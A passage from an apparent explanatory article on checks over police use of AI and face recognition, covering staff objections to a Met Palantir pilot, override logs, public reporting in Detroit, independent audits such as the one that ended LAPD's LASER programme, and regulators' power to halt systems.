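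The force says that the tool supports rather than replaces professional judgement. Police usually give the public this assurance about AI, but their own staff didn't find it sufficient. Computer Weekly's *Met Palantir pilot* (2026) found gaps in the pilot's data protection assessment, including on transparency and consultation with staff.

Some of the federation's objections are stronger than others. An employer can reasonably compare shift records with overtime claims, and the public has a strong interest in finding officers who abuse their power. Tracking officers on their days off is much harder to justify. Suspects make the same complaint about context, but officers are better placed to press it because they have a staff association and lawyers, and are notified of an investigation. A man whose face appears eighth in a list of candidates may never learn that he was on it.

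### Which checks have changed what police do

Lawsuits come after the harm, and most people can't bring one. Four other checks could work earlier, though the evidence for them is uneven.

An override log records when officers accept or reject a machine's answer. No police force seems to have published evidence that its log changed how it worked. But records of human reviews of airline passenger matches helped the EU's Court of Justice decide that a person must review every match. A log can therefore be useful to a court even if the police force that keeps it does nothing with it.

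Outsiders can learn from public registers and reports which tools exist and how often police use them. Detroit's police board has required weekly reports on face recognition since 2019. The reports didn't prevent Woodruff's arrest in 2023, but the public knows that searches later fell partly from the board's figures. A defence lawyer could use the registry that PoliceAI has promised to find out that a tool exists, but she would still need disclosure to learn whether police used it on her client.

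Independent audits have a better record. In 2019 the inspector general of the Los Angeles Police Commission found that police had used inconsistent criteria to pick out "chronic offenders" under a data-driven programme called LASER, and the department ended the programme the next month. In Britain, the National Physical Laboratory measured bias in the national face search, and the Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm. Bodies outside the police carried out both audits, and the findings are public. The Detroit police department's own civil rights division carried out the audit there, and the public hasn't seen its findings.

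Few inspectors can stop a system. Cooke could criticise West Midlands Police but not order it to do anything, and he noted that judging individual conduct wasn't his job. Data protection authorities have more power. Italy's authority blocked a live face recognition system in 2021, before the police had put it into use, because no law adequately provided for it. It is easier to establish that a system lacks a legal basis than that its error rate is unacceptable, because an inspector can measure errors only with access to the software and to cases where the right answer is known. Without that access, inspectors who can stop a system will mostly catch paperwork failures, as Mopac did.
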